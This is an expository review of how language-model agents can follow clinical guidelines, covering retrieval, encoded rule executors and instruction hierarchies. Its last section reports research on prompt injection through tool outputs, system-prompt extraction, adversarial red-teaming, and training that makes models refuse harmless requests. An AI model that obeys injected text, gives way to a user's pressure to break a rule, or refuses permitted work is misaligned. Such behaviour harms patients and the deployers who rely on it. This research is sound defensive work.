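Web search saves the deployer from maintaining a collection but gives it less control over what reaches the model. In the *BMJ Best Practice* study, each model wrote a batch of queries and received short extracts from the top two Google results for each. The search raised adherence on the core cases by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. Having a model draft four answers and combine them raised adherence by 2.2 points without supplying any new text, which suggests that the models had already learned some of what their answers left out.

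Search helped more where the models' training was weaker. It raised adherence by 4.2 points on International cases and by 4.6 points on guidance that had recently changed, while scores on the matching US cases fell by 0.4 points. Supplying the correct monograph helped far more in both tests. A single round of searching can miss a recent revision or return an American page for a British question, and an open search could retrieve a forged guideline. Letting the model search repeatedly, or restricting it to the websites of the relevant health authorities, might work better than this study's method.

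### The wrong country or the wrong edition

Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote 731 pairs of test cases in which the correct treatment depends on the country. One pair concerns a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US monograph recommends a statin for people with diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The International monograph follows NICE, under which doctors routinely offer one only at a risk of 10% or more. She should therefore start the drug in the United States but not in Britain.

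The researchers wrote 630 cases on guidance that had changed over time. In one, a 57-year-old man has slightly raised blood pressure and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 8.4%. Earlier American guidance set the threshold for drug treatment at 10%, so he would have received only lifestyle advice. The updated guidance lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies for medication.

Supplying the matching regional monograph raised adherence on International cases by 18.9 points, to an average of 77.0%, which was still below the 82.4% on US cases. Where guidance had changed, the models averaged 70.9% without any text and about 86% with the revised monograph. All the models did worse with the wrong country's monograph or the outdated version than with no guideline at all.

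The models' tendency to follow supplied text explains both results. When a British practice supplies a British rule, it needs its agent to follow that rule instead of the American one it learned in training. An agent that does this will also set aside a correct rule when someone supplies an obsolete one. A model that relied more on its training would be safer with a bad document collection but harder to adapt to a new country. The deployer therefore has to make sure the documents are right, because it can't solve the problem just by choosing a more or less compliant model.

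Even with the right document, the models were wrong in almost a quarter of International cases. The researchers designed these cases so that the regional difference would decide the treatment, and such errors would be less common with ordinary patients. They also supplied full monographs, so the models may have picked the wrong rule from the right text, as in the back-pain case. Excerpts might reduce such errors, but the regional test did not include them. The International monographs draw on American guidelines as well as British, European and Australasian ones, so an agent in Leeds could receive the matching edition and still find an American recommendation in it.

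### Answers in the guideline's own words

A model may have the correct passage and still change its meaning when rewording it. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested a way to avoid rewording. A model chooses one guideline from an index, then receives it with numbered lines and returns only the numbers of the lines that answer the question. Ordinary software prints those lines. The model cannot invent a dose, because it writes none of the text that the reader sees. A model told to copy a passage word for word could still change a word, because it generates each one.

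The researchers tried this on three collections of guidelines. The two local collections were short guidelines on acute care from University College London Hospital (UCLH) and longer ones, mostly on cancer, from Somerset NHS Foundation Trust. The third was ten national guidelines from NICE. Three clinicians from the research team rated GPT-OSS-120B's answers to 96 questions about the UCLH guidelines, comparing line selection with a method in which the model had to copy out the smallest safe set of sentences.

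| Clinicians' rating | Line selection | Smallest safe set |
|---|---|---|
| Just right | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The prompts probably account for much of this difference. The line-selection prompt told the model to include a line if it was unsure, while the other prompt asked for as little as possible. For doctors on a ward, unnecessary lines are usually less of a problem than missing ones. For pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, the shorter answer left out a drug to protect the stomach and a follow-up with cardiology.

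Unnecessary lines become a bigger problem in long guidelines. On the NICE collection, GPT-5-mini selected an average of 441 words per question, while the reference answers averaged 28. In another method, one model drafted an answer from memory, and a second selected guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. With all three models tested on this collection, this method produced shorter answers and recovered more of the medical terms in the reference than selection without a draft. But if the draft assumes American practice, it might steer the selection towards the wrong part of a British document.

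Quoting exactly does not ensure the answer is right. The clinicians rated four of the 96 line-selection answers as irrelevant. The method also does not handle tables or flowcharts, which often contain the part of a guideline that doctors use most. One answer about discharging patients with kidney-stone pain omitted the criteria for stone size and position because they were in a table.

Guideline wording can be a problem for patients. Guidelines are written for clinicians, and Ive and colleagues tested questions that clinicians might ask. A mother in Leeds who asked for antibiotics for her daughter would read "Do not offer an antibiotic prescription", which doesn't explain why antibiotics won't help or what she should watch for. An agent that speaks to patients has to rephrase the guideline. It could show the original lines beside its explanation so a doctor reviewing the conversation can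 compare them.

### Keeping the collection current and local

Guidance changes quickly enough that the documents supplied to the model need regular updates. Between December 2025 and September 2026, *BMJ Best Practice* revised 283 of the 354 US monographs that Bergamaschi and colleagues studied. They found substantive clinical changes in 140, or about 40% of the 354. A deployer that reviewed its documents once a year would probably be using some outdated advice for much of the year.

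A search can still return an old edition, such as NHS England's interim strep guidance, if it stays in the collection after the new one is added. The two may be almost identical apart from one number, so a search based on similarity of meaning may rank the old one as high as the new one.

The deployer can prevent this by recording who issued each document, where it applies, when it took effect and when it expires or is due for review. The software can then exclude documents for other places and dates before it searches. It should take the location from the deployer's configuration, not the conversation, because a mother who lives in Leeds may mention that she is on holiday in Florida. Where a local document modifies a national one, as the south east London guidance did during the antibiotic shortages, the record should also show which takes precedence, so that the model is not left to choose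 between them.

When a guideline changes, the deployer also has to replace any excerpts or system-prompt rules based on the old edition. It can then test the agent on a few patients whose treatment depends on the change, such as the man with a cardiovascular risk of 8.4%. Testing on most other patients would not reveal a mistake, because they would receive the same advice under both editions. If the software logs the edition used for each answer, the deployer can later find the patients who received outdated advice.

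### From better plans to healthier patients

Improving an agent's guideline adherence does not necessarily improve patients' health. Bergamaschi and colleagues had nine primary care physicians write plans for 200 cases, then revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. Adherence rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, but no group revised its plans without AI, so part of the gain may have come from a second look. The grading also penalised omissions more than unnecessary tests, which favours long lists over the short plans that busy doctors tend to write.

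Researchers in Kenya have studied clinical decision support with real patients at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who are trained to diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians. *Primary care in Kenya*, by Korom and Kiptinness, describes an earlier decision-support system, built into Penda's patient records, that covered more than 300 common complaints and diagnoses. Penda later introduced AI Consult, a language-model tool that is adapted to local guidance and advises clinicians during consultations.

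Local guidance inside a tool can help a patient only if the clinician opens the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 78,366 consultations at 16 Penda clinics over three months in 2024, and clinicians used the decision support tool in 46.8% of them. By September, use had passed 80% at one clinic but was still below 50% at others.

According to Bergamaschi and colleagues, a quality-improvement study of AI Consult by Korom and others reported fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested essentially the same system more strictly, in a cluster-randomised trial, which randomly assigns groups rather than individual patients to use a tool or go without it. The trial again found better documentation and treatment plans, but no statistically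 significant reduction in treatment failure within 14 days.

The result does not rule out a benefit. Many illnesses seen in primary care, such as most sore throats, clear up within two weeks even if the treatment plan is poor, so better plans may make only a small difference in that time. A 14-day measure also misses some benefits of following a guideline, such as slower growth in antibiotic resistance. The trial evaluated the tool as a whole, so it cannot show how much the local guidance contributed. Measuring that would require comparing versions of the tool with and without Kenyan guidance.

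## Turning guidelines into rules that software executes

A model can receive the right guideline and still apply the wrong rule from it, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did when it delayed an urgent back scan. Some developers therefore write the guideline as a program that ordinary software runs on the facts about the patient, so the model no longer makes the decision.

### Encoded guidelines before language models

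The idea of having software execute guidelines is much older than language models. *What Role Can Process Mining Play in Recurrent Clinical Guidelines Issues?* traces it to two systems of the early 1980s, ONCOCIN and HELP. Researchers later designed special languages for writing guidelines as code. In Arden Syntax, each module encodes one medical decision and specifies when the rule becomes relevant, which conditions must hold, and what the software then does. That suits a single alert, such as a warning about a dangerous blood result. PROforma links decisions, requests for information and actions into a plan, so it can describe care that continues for months.

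*Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* (Sutton, Taylor and Earle, 2006) describes a high blood pressure guideline written in PROforma for six community pharmacies. The pharmacist measures the patient's blood pressure, and the software advises a return visit in two, four or eight weeks, or an urgent referral. If the medication needs changing, the software passes its advice to a GP, who has the authority to prescribe. The lead clinician first wrote the rules on paper. When the team discussed that version, they found ambiguities that needed more clinical input, because software can only run rules that are stated precisely.

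Encoded rules are still in use. *Playing in the clinical decision support sandbox* describes a newer language, Clinical Quality Language, which the US Medicare and Medicaid programmes have adopted. But someone has traditionally had to write each rule by hand, and the software needs facts as numbers and fixed categories. A mother's message to the Leeds practice isn't written that way. Language models can help with both problems by drafting the code and extracting facts from ordinary writing.

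### How MedDEx divides the work

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* describes MedDEx, a system in which a language model reads the patient's record, a rule executor makes the decision, and the model writes the answer. The researchers prepare a rule pack for each guideline in advance. Each pack contains the conditions the guideline depends on, rules for working out further conditions from raw findings, and a decision graph that connects the conditions to treatments.

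For each patient, the system then goes through four steps:

1. The model reads the record and gives each condition a value from a fixed set, such as "yes" or "no". It can't reply with a sentence.
2. The software works out the derived conditions. For lung cancer, the model reports the tumour's size, the affected lymph nodes and any spread, and the software calculates the stage.
3. The software walks through the decision graph. At each branching point the facts determine the next step, until the walk ends at a set of permitted decisions. The set may contain one treatment or several.
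4. The model receives the record, the facts and the guideline text for the permitted decisions, and writes the answer.

Only the first and last steps involve a language model.

The researchers compared MedDEx with other methods on MEGA-CDP, the pathway test by Chen and colleagues, and on MedGUIDE, which has 7,747 multiple-choice questions based on 53 clinical decision trees. The table shows the results with the model Qwen3-8B. In MedAgents, several copies of the model play specialists who discuss the case.

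| Method | MEGA-CDP: agreement with the conclusion | MedGUIDE: accuracy | Model calls per MEGA-CDP case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model call | 83.17% | 68.77% | 1.0 |
| Retrieval | 76.00% | 51.68% | 1.0 |
| MedAgents | 77.15% | 69.36% | 20.5 |
| MedDEx | 96.29% | 69.70% | 2.3 |

A rule executor helps most when the guideline leaves only one answer. On MedGUIDE, MedDEx gained less than one point over a single model call. The researchers' explanation is that several answer options may remain after the executor finishes, leaving the model to choose among them.

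The MEGA-CDP percentages are averages of a judge's scores, not shares of cases. Chen and colleagues, who counted each conclusion as right or wrong, put Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 60.94% working alone. The 96.29% overstates how reliable MedDEx would be in a clinic, because the researchers compiled its rules from the decision trees behind the test cases. If a tree misstates its guideline, the rules and the reference answers contain the same mistake, so MedDEx loses no marks for it. The comparison between methods is fairer, because every method received the same guideline knowledge.

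All the tested models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A larger model would probably make fewer mistakes when following the rules unaided, leaving less for an executor to fix, but it is unclear how much less. GPT-5.4 scored only about two points higher than Qwen3-8B in the single-turn test on the measure that Chen and colleagues used.

### Real records and wrong facts

The third test in the study, LungCURE, uses 1,000 real lung-cancer records and the treating clinicians' plans. One experiment isolated the decision step by giving every method the same patient facts and the correct cancer stage, then having it pick which of nine treatment scenarios applied. With only a list of the scenarios, the model matched the clinicians' plans in 38.3% of cases. Adding the guideline's entry rules raised this to 59.5%. Adding instructions to reason step by step brought no improvement, and also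 adding nine worked examples lowered the share to 35.4%. The rule executor matched the clinicians' plans in 79.9% of cases.

This is better evidence for the executor than the MEGA-CDP scores, because the reference comes from doctors rather than from the trees. It is still imperfect, because a keyword program derived each scenario from the doctor's written plan, and nobody independently checked whether the plan was right.

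The executor did worse when it depended on findings that the model extracted from the record. With the full MedDEx pipeline, Qwen2.5-7B and the unchanged executor matched 67.0% of the English cases. The match fell to 24.7% when the researchers replaced the fixed values with a free-text summary and let the model estimate the stage itself. In the full system, the software calculated exactly the right stage for only 26.9% of patients, compared with 8.1% for the model's own estimates. The staging rules are standard, so most of the software's errors probably came from the extracted findings.

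The executor also helped by reducing how much the model had to read. When the researchers supplied the text for all nine scenarios instead of only the selected one, agreement with the clinicians' treatment fell by 15.7 points. Bergamaschi and colleagues similarly found that models do better with the right excerpt than with a whole monograph.

Separate steps make mistakes easier to find. In one case, a patient's tumour had been removed and one nearby lymph node had tested positive. A competing system recorded the node as negative and so calculated the wrong stage. Its final plan still had the right drug, so a doctor who looked only at the plan might have missed the mistake, but it is plain in the list of extracted facts.

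### "Not stated" and "denied"

A system with fixed values needs some way to handle facts the record doesn't mention. MedDEx allowed "unknown" for several facts, such as the type of tumour, and used default values elsewhere. A default can be dangerous because it may be a guess, such as "no" when nobody has asked whether a child has a weakened immune system.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VerClin, a system that gives every condition one of four truth values, shown here for "the boy has a cough".

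| Value | What the input contains |
|---|---|
| Entailed | His mother says he is coughing |
| Contradicted | His mother says he has no cough |
| Both | His mother says he has no cough, but a nurse's note from the same morning records one |
| Unknown | Nobody has mentioned a cough |

The software combines these values by fixed rules. If a guideline requires several findings together, the software treats the requirement as met only when all of them are entailed, and rejects it when any is contradicted. If any one of several findings is enough, the software treats the requirement as met when at least one is entailed, and rejects it only when all are contradicted. In most other cases, the result is "both" or "unknown".

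Each guideline has triggers, which make it relevant, and hard exclusions, which rule it out. A proved exclusion overrides a proved trigger. If the evidence about an exclusion conflicts, the software marks the guideline as unresolved. If the exclusion is unknown, a proved trigger still stands. This keeps useful guidance available when a record is incomplete, but it would be a poor way to handle a possible penicillin allergy. An agent talking to the boy's mother should ask her about allergies before continuing.

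When an unknown condition could change the result of this logic, VerClin has a language model judge only that condition and cite the evidence for its judgment. Further model calls, each in the role of a medical specialist, then decide whether a matched guideline suits the patient. VerClin keeps the guideline if at least one specialist accepts it.

Fan and colleagues also wanted to stop unlikely but dangerous possibilities from disappearing. They give the example of a 52-year-old man with chest tightness, a normal first heart test, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. The normal heart test doesn't rule out a clot in the lung. VerClin sorts the accepted guidance by a simple sum, with the lowest number first:

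position = 1 + priority rank (0 for critical to 3 for low) + trigger rank (0 for strong to 2 for weak)

Critical guidance with a weak trigger scores 3, the same as medium-priority guidance with a strong trigger. The sum affects only the order in which the final model receives the guidance. It is not an estimate of how likely the diagnosis is.

On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult healthcare conversations that a grader marks against written criteria, VerClin scored 50.44. GPT-5.2 scored 45.71 with retrieval and 37.64 alone at its default setting. On 211 selected cases from another test, LLMEval-Med, VerClin and GPT-5.2 with retrieval both scored 90.52.

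These scores don't show how VerClin would perform with a health authority's guidelines. Fan and colleagues drew its guidance from benchmark rubrics, so its rules resemble the grading criteria. They excluded the test set when extracting guidance from HealthBench. But their figures for the specialist step separate guidance written for the case being answered from guidance written for other cases, so some rules may have come from the rubrics of the test cases themselves. The retrieval system searched the same guidance, so comparing VerClin with it is fairer than comparing VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone.

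The researchers also corrected VerClin's rules by studying its failures on the benchmarks used to test it. On HealthBench Professional, a set of clinicians' conversations, VerClin scored 74.20 with those corrections and 69.45 without them, while retrieval scored 69.89. VerClin's advantage over retrieval on this benchmark therefore seems to depend on having been fitted to the test.

Nothing checks VerClin's final answer. The software passes the accepted guidance to GPT-5.2 with an instruction to include it, but GPT-5.2 can leave some of it out or contradict it.

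### Converting NICE guidelines into code

Software will apply a badly written rule as consistently as a good one, so the conversion needs to be accurate. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, tested how well a language model can do it. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to convert NICE guidance on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer into answer set programming, a language whose rules specify what follows when certain conditions hold.

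The model first listed the medical terms in the guideline, then the relationships between them, such as "have" and "offer", and then wrote the rules. This produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians independently compared each rule with the original text, with the help of a plain-English version.

Clinicians judged most of the pancreatic-cancer recommendations correct, and rated an average of 54.8% of the lung-cancer recommendations completely correct. A simpler method that wrote the rules in one step scored 58.2% for lung cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The lung rules may have been worse partly because all six worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic guidance.

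Claude rarely invented content. More often it dropped a detail, such as the word "urgent". It also had trouble with the order of events, and repeatedly failed to encode that a scan should come before draining a bile duct. Some recommendations could not be translated into rules because they don't describe a decision about a patient, such as a statement that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan.

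People make encoding mistakes too. NICE recommends considering an urgent scan for people "aged 60 and over" who have weight loss and certain other symptoms. A worked example in the researchers' prompt encodes this as older than 60, which would exclude a patient who has just turned 60. Claude's version of the rule has the correct threshold.

The researchers then ran the pancreatic rules on 20 patient descriptions written by oncologists. The system produced 77% of the recommendations it should have, and 89% of those it produced were right. Gupta and colleagues attribute most errors to facts that the model missed or added when reading the descriptions, not to the rules. The system missed one recommendation for all seven patients to whom it should have applied. An error this consistent is easier to detect in testing, but in a clinic it would affect every similar patient until somebody noticed.

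Their system treats anything missing from the facts as false. One rule is to offer a scan to people with an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice. If the record never mentions jaundice, the rule applies as though a doctor had looked for it and found none, whereas VerClin would return "unknown". Partly for this reason, Gupta and colleagues consider oversight by clinicians necessary in practice.

Other projects do less clinical checking. For MedDEx, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the code, and the researchers reviewed it themselves, which they acknowledge is not independent clinical validation. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a pipeline that converts recommendations into decision trees and then into Python functions. Automated checks confirm that each function runs and agrees with its tree, but they would not catch an exception missing from the tree itself. To find that kind of error, someone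 who knows the medicine has to compare the rule with the guideline.

### One sore throat, run twice

The sore-throat rule for the Leeds practice is short enough to encode in full. The table combines the recommendations in NICE's *Sore throat (acute)* (2018) with the practice's own rule for young children. The software checks the rows from top to bottom and stops at the first one that applies.

| Condition | Permitted decisions |
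|---|---|
| Severe infection throughout the body, or a severe complication such as an abscess beside the tonsil | Send to hospital |
| Under five | Pass to a doctor |
| Very unwell, signs of a more serious illness, or high risk of complications | Immediate antibiotic |
| FeverPAIN score of 0 or 1 | No antibiotic |
| FeverPAIN score of 2 or 3 | No antibiotic, or a back-up prescription |
| FeverPAIN score of 4 or 5 | Immediate antibiotic, or a back-up prescription |

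Even here, the programmer has to interpret the guideline. At a score of 4 or 5, NICE tells clinicians to "consider" an immediate or back-up prescription, which may leave room for a doctor to prescribe nothing, but the table doesn't allow for that. "High risk of complications" also needs a definition that software can use. Patient's *FeverPAIN score* (2026), a reference page for clinicians, includes immunosuppression and significant other illnesses among its reasons for caution, but "significant" needs defining too. If the programmer leaves the condition as a yes or no, the language model has to make the clinical judgement when it reads the message.

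Suppose the mother of the nine-year-old boy writes that he fell ill yesterday, had a fever last night and has no cough or cold. She has looked in his mouth with a torch and seen that his tonsils are slightly red with nothing on them, and that his tongue has a white coating. She confirms that he is otherwise well and has no long-term illness. The model extracts everything correctly in the first run, but in the second it mistakes the coating on his tongue for pus on his tonsils.

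| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Fever in the past 24 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Pus on the tonsils | No | **Yes** |
| Seen within three days of the first symptoms | Yes | Yes |
| Severely inflamed tonsils | No | No |
| No cough or cold | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 3 | 4 |
| Permitted decisions | No antibiotic, or a back-up prescription | Immediate antibiotic, or a back-up prescription |

The executor worked correctly both times. In the second run, the agent may draft an immediate prescription for a child who doesn't qualify for one, and a doctor who sees only the score has no reason to question it. Everyday descriptions of symptoms give a model many chances to make this kind of mistake. The practice could show the mother's words beside each extracted fact, so the doctor sees "white coating on his tongue" next to "pus on the tonsils: yes".

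The software can also work out when a missing fact matters. If the mother hadn't mentioned whether there was pus, the boy's score could be 3 or 4, and the agent would have to ask because the two scores permit different decisions. If he also had a cough, his score would be 2 or 3, and the agent could skip the question because the answer wouldn't change the prescription.

### What the executor guarantees

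The same rules and facts always produce the same permitted decisions. The American guidance that a model learned in training can't change the thresholds in the Leeds table. A parent who insists that the rules have changed can't change them either, because the software doesn't take its rules from the conversation.

The practice can also test the rule far more thoroughly than it could test a model. The table depends on eight yes-or-no facts (the five FeverPAIN points and the three conditions in the first rows), so software can quickly run all 256 combinations. When the threshold for treating children changed in December 2022, a practice with an encoded rule could have edited the affected row, repeated the test and seen which patients would get a different answer. It would still have had to notice the new guidance and reverse the edit the following February.

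The guarantee covers the decision given the extracted facts, but not the facts themselves or the final wording, which both come from the language model. After a fourth message from the boy's mother pressing for antibiotics, the model could record pus that she never described, and the executor would correctly apply the rules to that false record and permit an immediate antibiotic. The model could also record everything accurately, receive "no antibiotic, or a back-up prescription" from the executor, and still tell her to start the penicillin that night.

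## Which instructions the model should obey when they conflict

A rule executor's decision goes back to the language model as text, alongside the Leeds practice's system prompt and the mother's request for penicillin. The model must then give the decision more weight than her request.

### A ranking of sources

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of training a model to rank its sources of instructions. They argued that many attacks on language models work because models often give text from users and websites the same priority as the developer's instructions. They compared this to an operating system that lets every program run with full privileges. Their hierarchy puts the system prompt first, the user second, and tool outputs, such as web search results, last.

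OpenAI has since added a level. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives the newer order as system, developer, user, tool, where "system" means instructions from the company that provides the model. The Leeds practice would count as the developer, so its standing instructions would rank second.

The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If the mother asks for a reply in Polish, the agent should write in Polish, because nothing in the practice's instructions forbids it. If she tells the agent to skip the FeverPAIN score, it should ignore the request and carry on, or refuse if it can't proceed. Wallace and colleagues also wanted models to disregard requests unrelated to their task, such as a physics question put to a car-sales assistant. A clinic can't adopt that rule unchanged, because if the mother mentions that her husband has crushing chest pain, the agent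 has to tell her to call 999 even though the conversation was about a sore throat.

Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a procedure. It starts with all possible replies and goes through the sources from highest to lowest, keeping only the replies that satisfy each source's instructions. If a source's instructions would leave no replies at all, the procedure skips them:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

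Here Cᵢ is the set of replies that source *i* would accept, and Bᵢ is the set still allowed after considering it.

Suppose the mother asks in a single message for a reply in Polish and a penicillin prescription. Read literally, the formula discards both requests, because no reply that the practice allows would satisfy the two together. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Alignment*, avoid this by first splitting the input into single instructions. A model finds the pairs that contradict each other, and a solver then chooses the set with the greatest total weight that contains no contradictions. The weight of each instruction depends on its source:

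weight = B^(K − A)

A is the instruction's level, which is 0 for the system prompt, 1 for the user and 2 for tools and documents. K is the number of levels and B is a large constant. With three levels and B set to 100, a system prompt instruction weighs 1,000,000 and a user instruction weighs 10,000. The solver would keep the practice's rule and the request for Polish, and drop the request for penicillin.

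### Telling instructions from data

Before a model can rank instructions, it has to recognise which parts of its input are instructions. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a system prompt to list the main verbs in a text. The text is worded as an order to become a greeting bot and output a greeting. The model should list the verbs in the text without obeying it.

Medical records are full of instructions, such as "start amoxicillin today" in a discharge letter. The Leeds agent should treat that sentence as evidence of what a hospital doctor advised, and show it to the GP without acting on it.

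*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training models to treat high-priority instructions as functions and low-priority text as the data those functions work on. In the sore-throat rule, FeverPAIN is the function, and the mother's account of the fever and cough supplies its inputs. A rule executor enforces the separation between function and data in code, whereas a trained model only learns to behave as if that separation existed.

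Clinical guidelines fit the ranking less well. A retrieved NICE passage is written as an instruction, but it reaches the model through a search tool, which is the lowest-ranked source. The executor's decision arrives the same way. If the model applied the ranking mechanically, the mother's request would outrank both. Training might make this worse, because Wallace and colleagues taught their model to ignore any instruction in its web search results.

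The deployer can delegate authority in the system prompt, for example by stating that the executor's decision determines what the agent may draft. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) uses an authenticated permission checker to distinguish delegated authority from claimed authority. An assistant that obeys the checker is following the system prompt that told it to, but a document gains no authority by appearing in a tool's output and claiming to contain an authoritative decision.

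### Training a model to respect the ranking

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of priority. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had come from the highest level. When instructions conflicted, it learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. Its defence against attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

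Guo and colleagues, at OpenAI, used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each task has a high-ranking rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a short program that checks whether the response obeys it. A second model writes a message that conflicts with the rule. It tests drafts on the model in training and revises them based on which ones work, so the attacks become harder to resist as the model improves.

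After this training, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. They got the original model to break its rule in 36.2% of tasks and the trained model in 11.7%, although they made more attempts against the trained one. Most of the attackers could try dozens of times, which a patient is unlikely to do, but a persistent person can still sometimes get the trained model to break its rule.

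A model can score well on conflict tests by refusing everything that looks suspicious. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones in training, such as asking for a password that the system prompt marks as not confidential. Without these requests, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. Even with them, the trained model scored slightly lower than before on a measure of user preference.

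Developers can also label each token with its source. Ordinary markers show only where each message begins and ends. In a method that Wu and others proposed in 2024, and that Guo and colleagues describe, the model learns an extra set of numbers for each role, such as system or user, and adds it to the numbers that represent each token from that role. Every word from the mother would then be labelled as written by a user, even in a long message. The software still has to assign the right source, and the model still has to learn how to use the label.

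Most published methods for ranking instructions have only three or four levels, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which introduces a five-level method. A hospital could easily need more than four, because a consultant, a ward nurse and a patient might all type into the same agent, and the usual ranking treats all three as users.

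### How well models keep to it

McCauley and colleagues tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, of which 2,323 contained a conflict. The configurations averaged 84.6% in scenarios where the user challenged the system prompt and 69.6% in those where a tool returned text meant to redirect the model. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

The researchers also varied how firmly the system prompt stated its rule. The table shows results for direct challenges from users, based on the same 99 scenarios. The reinforced version includes an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The last version also prescribes a refusal, and the model passes only if it obeys the rule and gives that refusal.

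| Model | Plain rule | Reinforced rule | Reinforced rule with set refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium) | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

A few extra sentences in the system prompt therefore made a large difference for the weaker models and very little difference for the strongest. DeepSeek V3.1's drop in the last column doesn't necessarily mean it broke the original rule more often, because it may have obeyed the rule without giving the set refusal.

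Models kept to the rule in 85.8% of cases when users challenged it directly, and in 83.1% when users asked for something that would break it but didn't mention the rule. The drop was ten percentage points for Grok 4.20 with reasoning. A parent who asks for "whatever will get him well enough to fly on Saturday" is making the second kind of request, and probably doesn't know that a rule is involved.

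Compliance also depended on the type of rule. Models stayed within permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time and obeyed a ban on one particular tool 89.5% of the time, but they kept required details in their answers only 68.7% of the time. A deployer that tests whether its agent stays on permitted topics therefore learns little about whether a user can persuade it to leave out a warning.

Every scenario in this benchmark has a single user message. Yang and colleagues also tested two-message conversations, using much smaller models. In one example, the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for at least three. In single-message cases, Qwen3-4B followed rules like these 88.4% of the time when there was no conflict and 33.5% of the time when there was. In two-message conversations, those rates were 89.8% and 26.6%.

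Scores fell most when the user repeated the conflicting demand. A firmer system prompt helped the models recover if the user made the demand only in the first message. When the user repeated it in the second, most models without special training scored below 15% with an ordinary system prompt, and firmer wording did not solve the problem. The researchers' best training method raised Qwen3-4B's score on conflicts to 47.6% with one message and 36.6% over several, which is still too low for use in a clinic.

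Some of the training data may also have taught the model to refuse requests that don't conflict with the system prompt. In one training example from Yang and colleagues, the system prompt requires answers in a data format called JSON, and the user asks for a poem about the sea. The response given as correct is an error message saying that the model can't write a poem because JSON is required. But JSON can contain a poem, so the two instructions don't conflict. A medical agent trained this way might treat a mother's request for an explanation as a challenge to the rule against antibiotics.

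### What carries over to medical rules

Some of these findings should apply to medical agents because they concern how models generally handle competing instructions. The wording of the system prompt and the user's persistence both affect which instructions a model follows. Models differ enough that a deployer needs to test the one it plans to use, and to test again after changing it.

The percentages are unlikely to carry over to clinical guidelines. McCauley and colleagues set some scenarios in healthcare, but their seven categories of rule cover matters such as format, topic, accuracy, disclosure and tool use, and none covers whether a model keeps to a treatment threshold. The researchers also warn against treating the health scenarios as an assessment of reliability in healthcare.

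A bigger difference is that most of these rules don't depend on the user's circumstances. A model can avoid a banned word without deciding whether to believe the user, but the Leeds agent has to use the facts the mother gives without letting her change the rule. The closest match is a group of IH-Challenge tasks in which the model must find the latest city named in a message and report it in a fixed format, whatever other instructions the message contains. These tasks do require using a message as data, but identifying a city is far easier than judging whether a parent has described severely inflamed tonsils.

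Clinical rules also contain exceptions and vary in strength. Guo and colleagues deliberately chose rules that a short program could check. Such a program could not easily decide whether an agent had given proper weight to the word "consider" in a NICE recommendation. Training on simple rules made their model better at following written safety policies. Some of the benefit may extend to clinical policies, but these studies did not measure that.

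### What a deployer may and may not change

The companies that develop models publish documents describing whose instructions should prevail, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy and instruction has a level of authority, and that the model should follow the spirit of higher-ranking instructions as well as their wording. Users and developers cannot override a small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions. Below these rules are defaults that people can change. The general principle, which OpenAI quotes on its alignment blog, is that the assistant should try to follow all applicable instructions except those that conflict with a higher authority.

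The Leeds practice can therefore narrow what its agent does, but it can't use the system prompt to authorise something that a hard rule forbids. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) recognised that following a developer's instructions can cause harm, and made exceptions for certain categories of request. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the 18 August 2026 revision of the document clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, and adds a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

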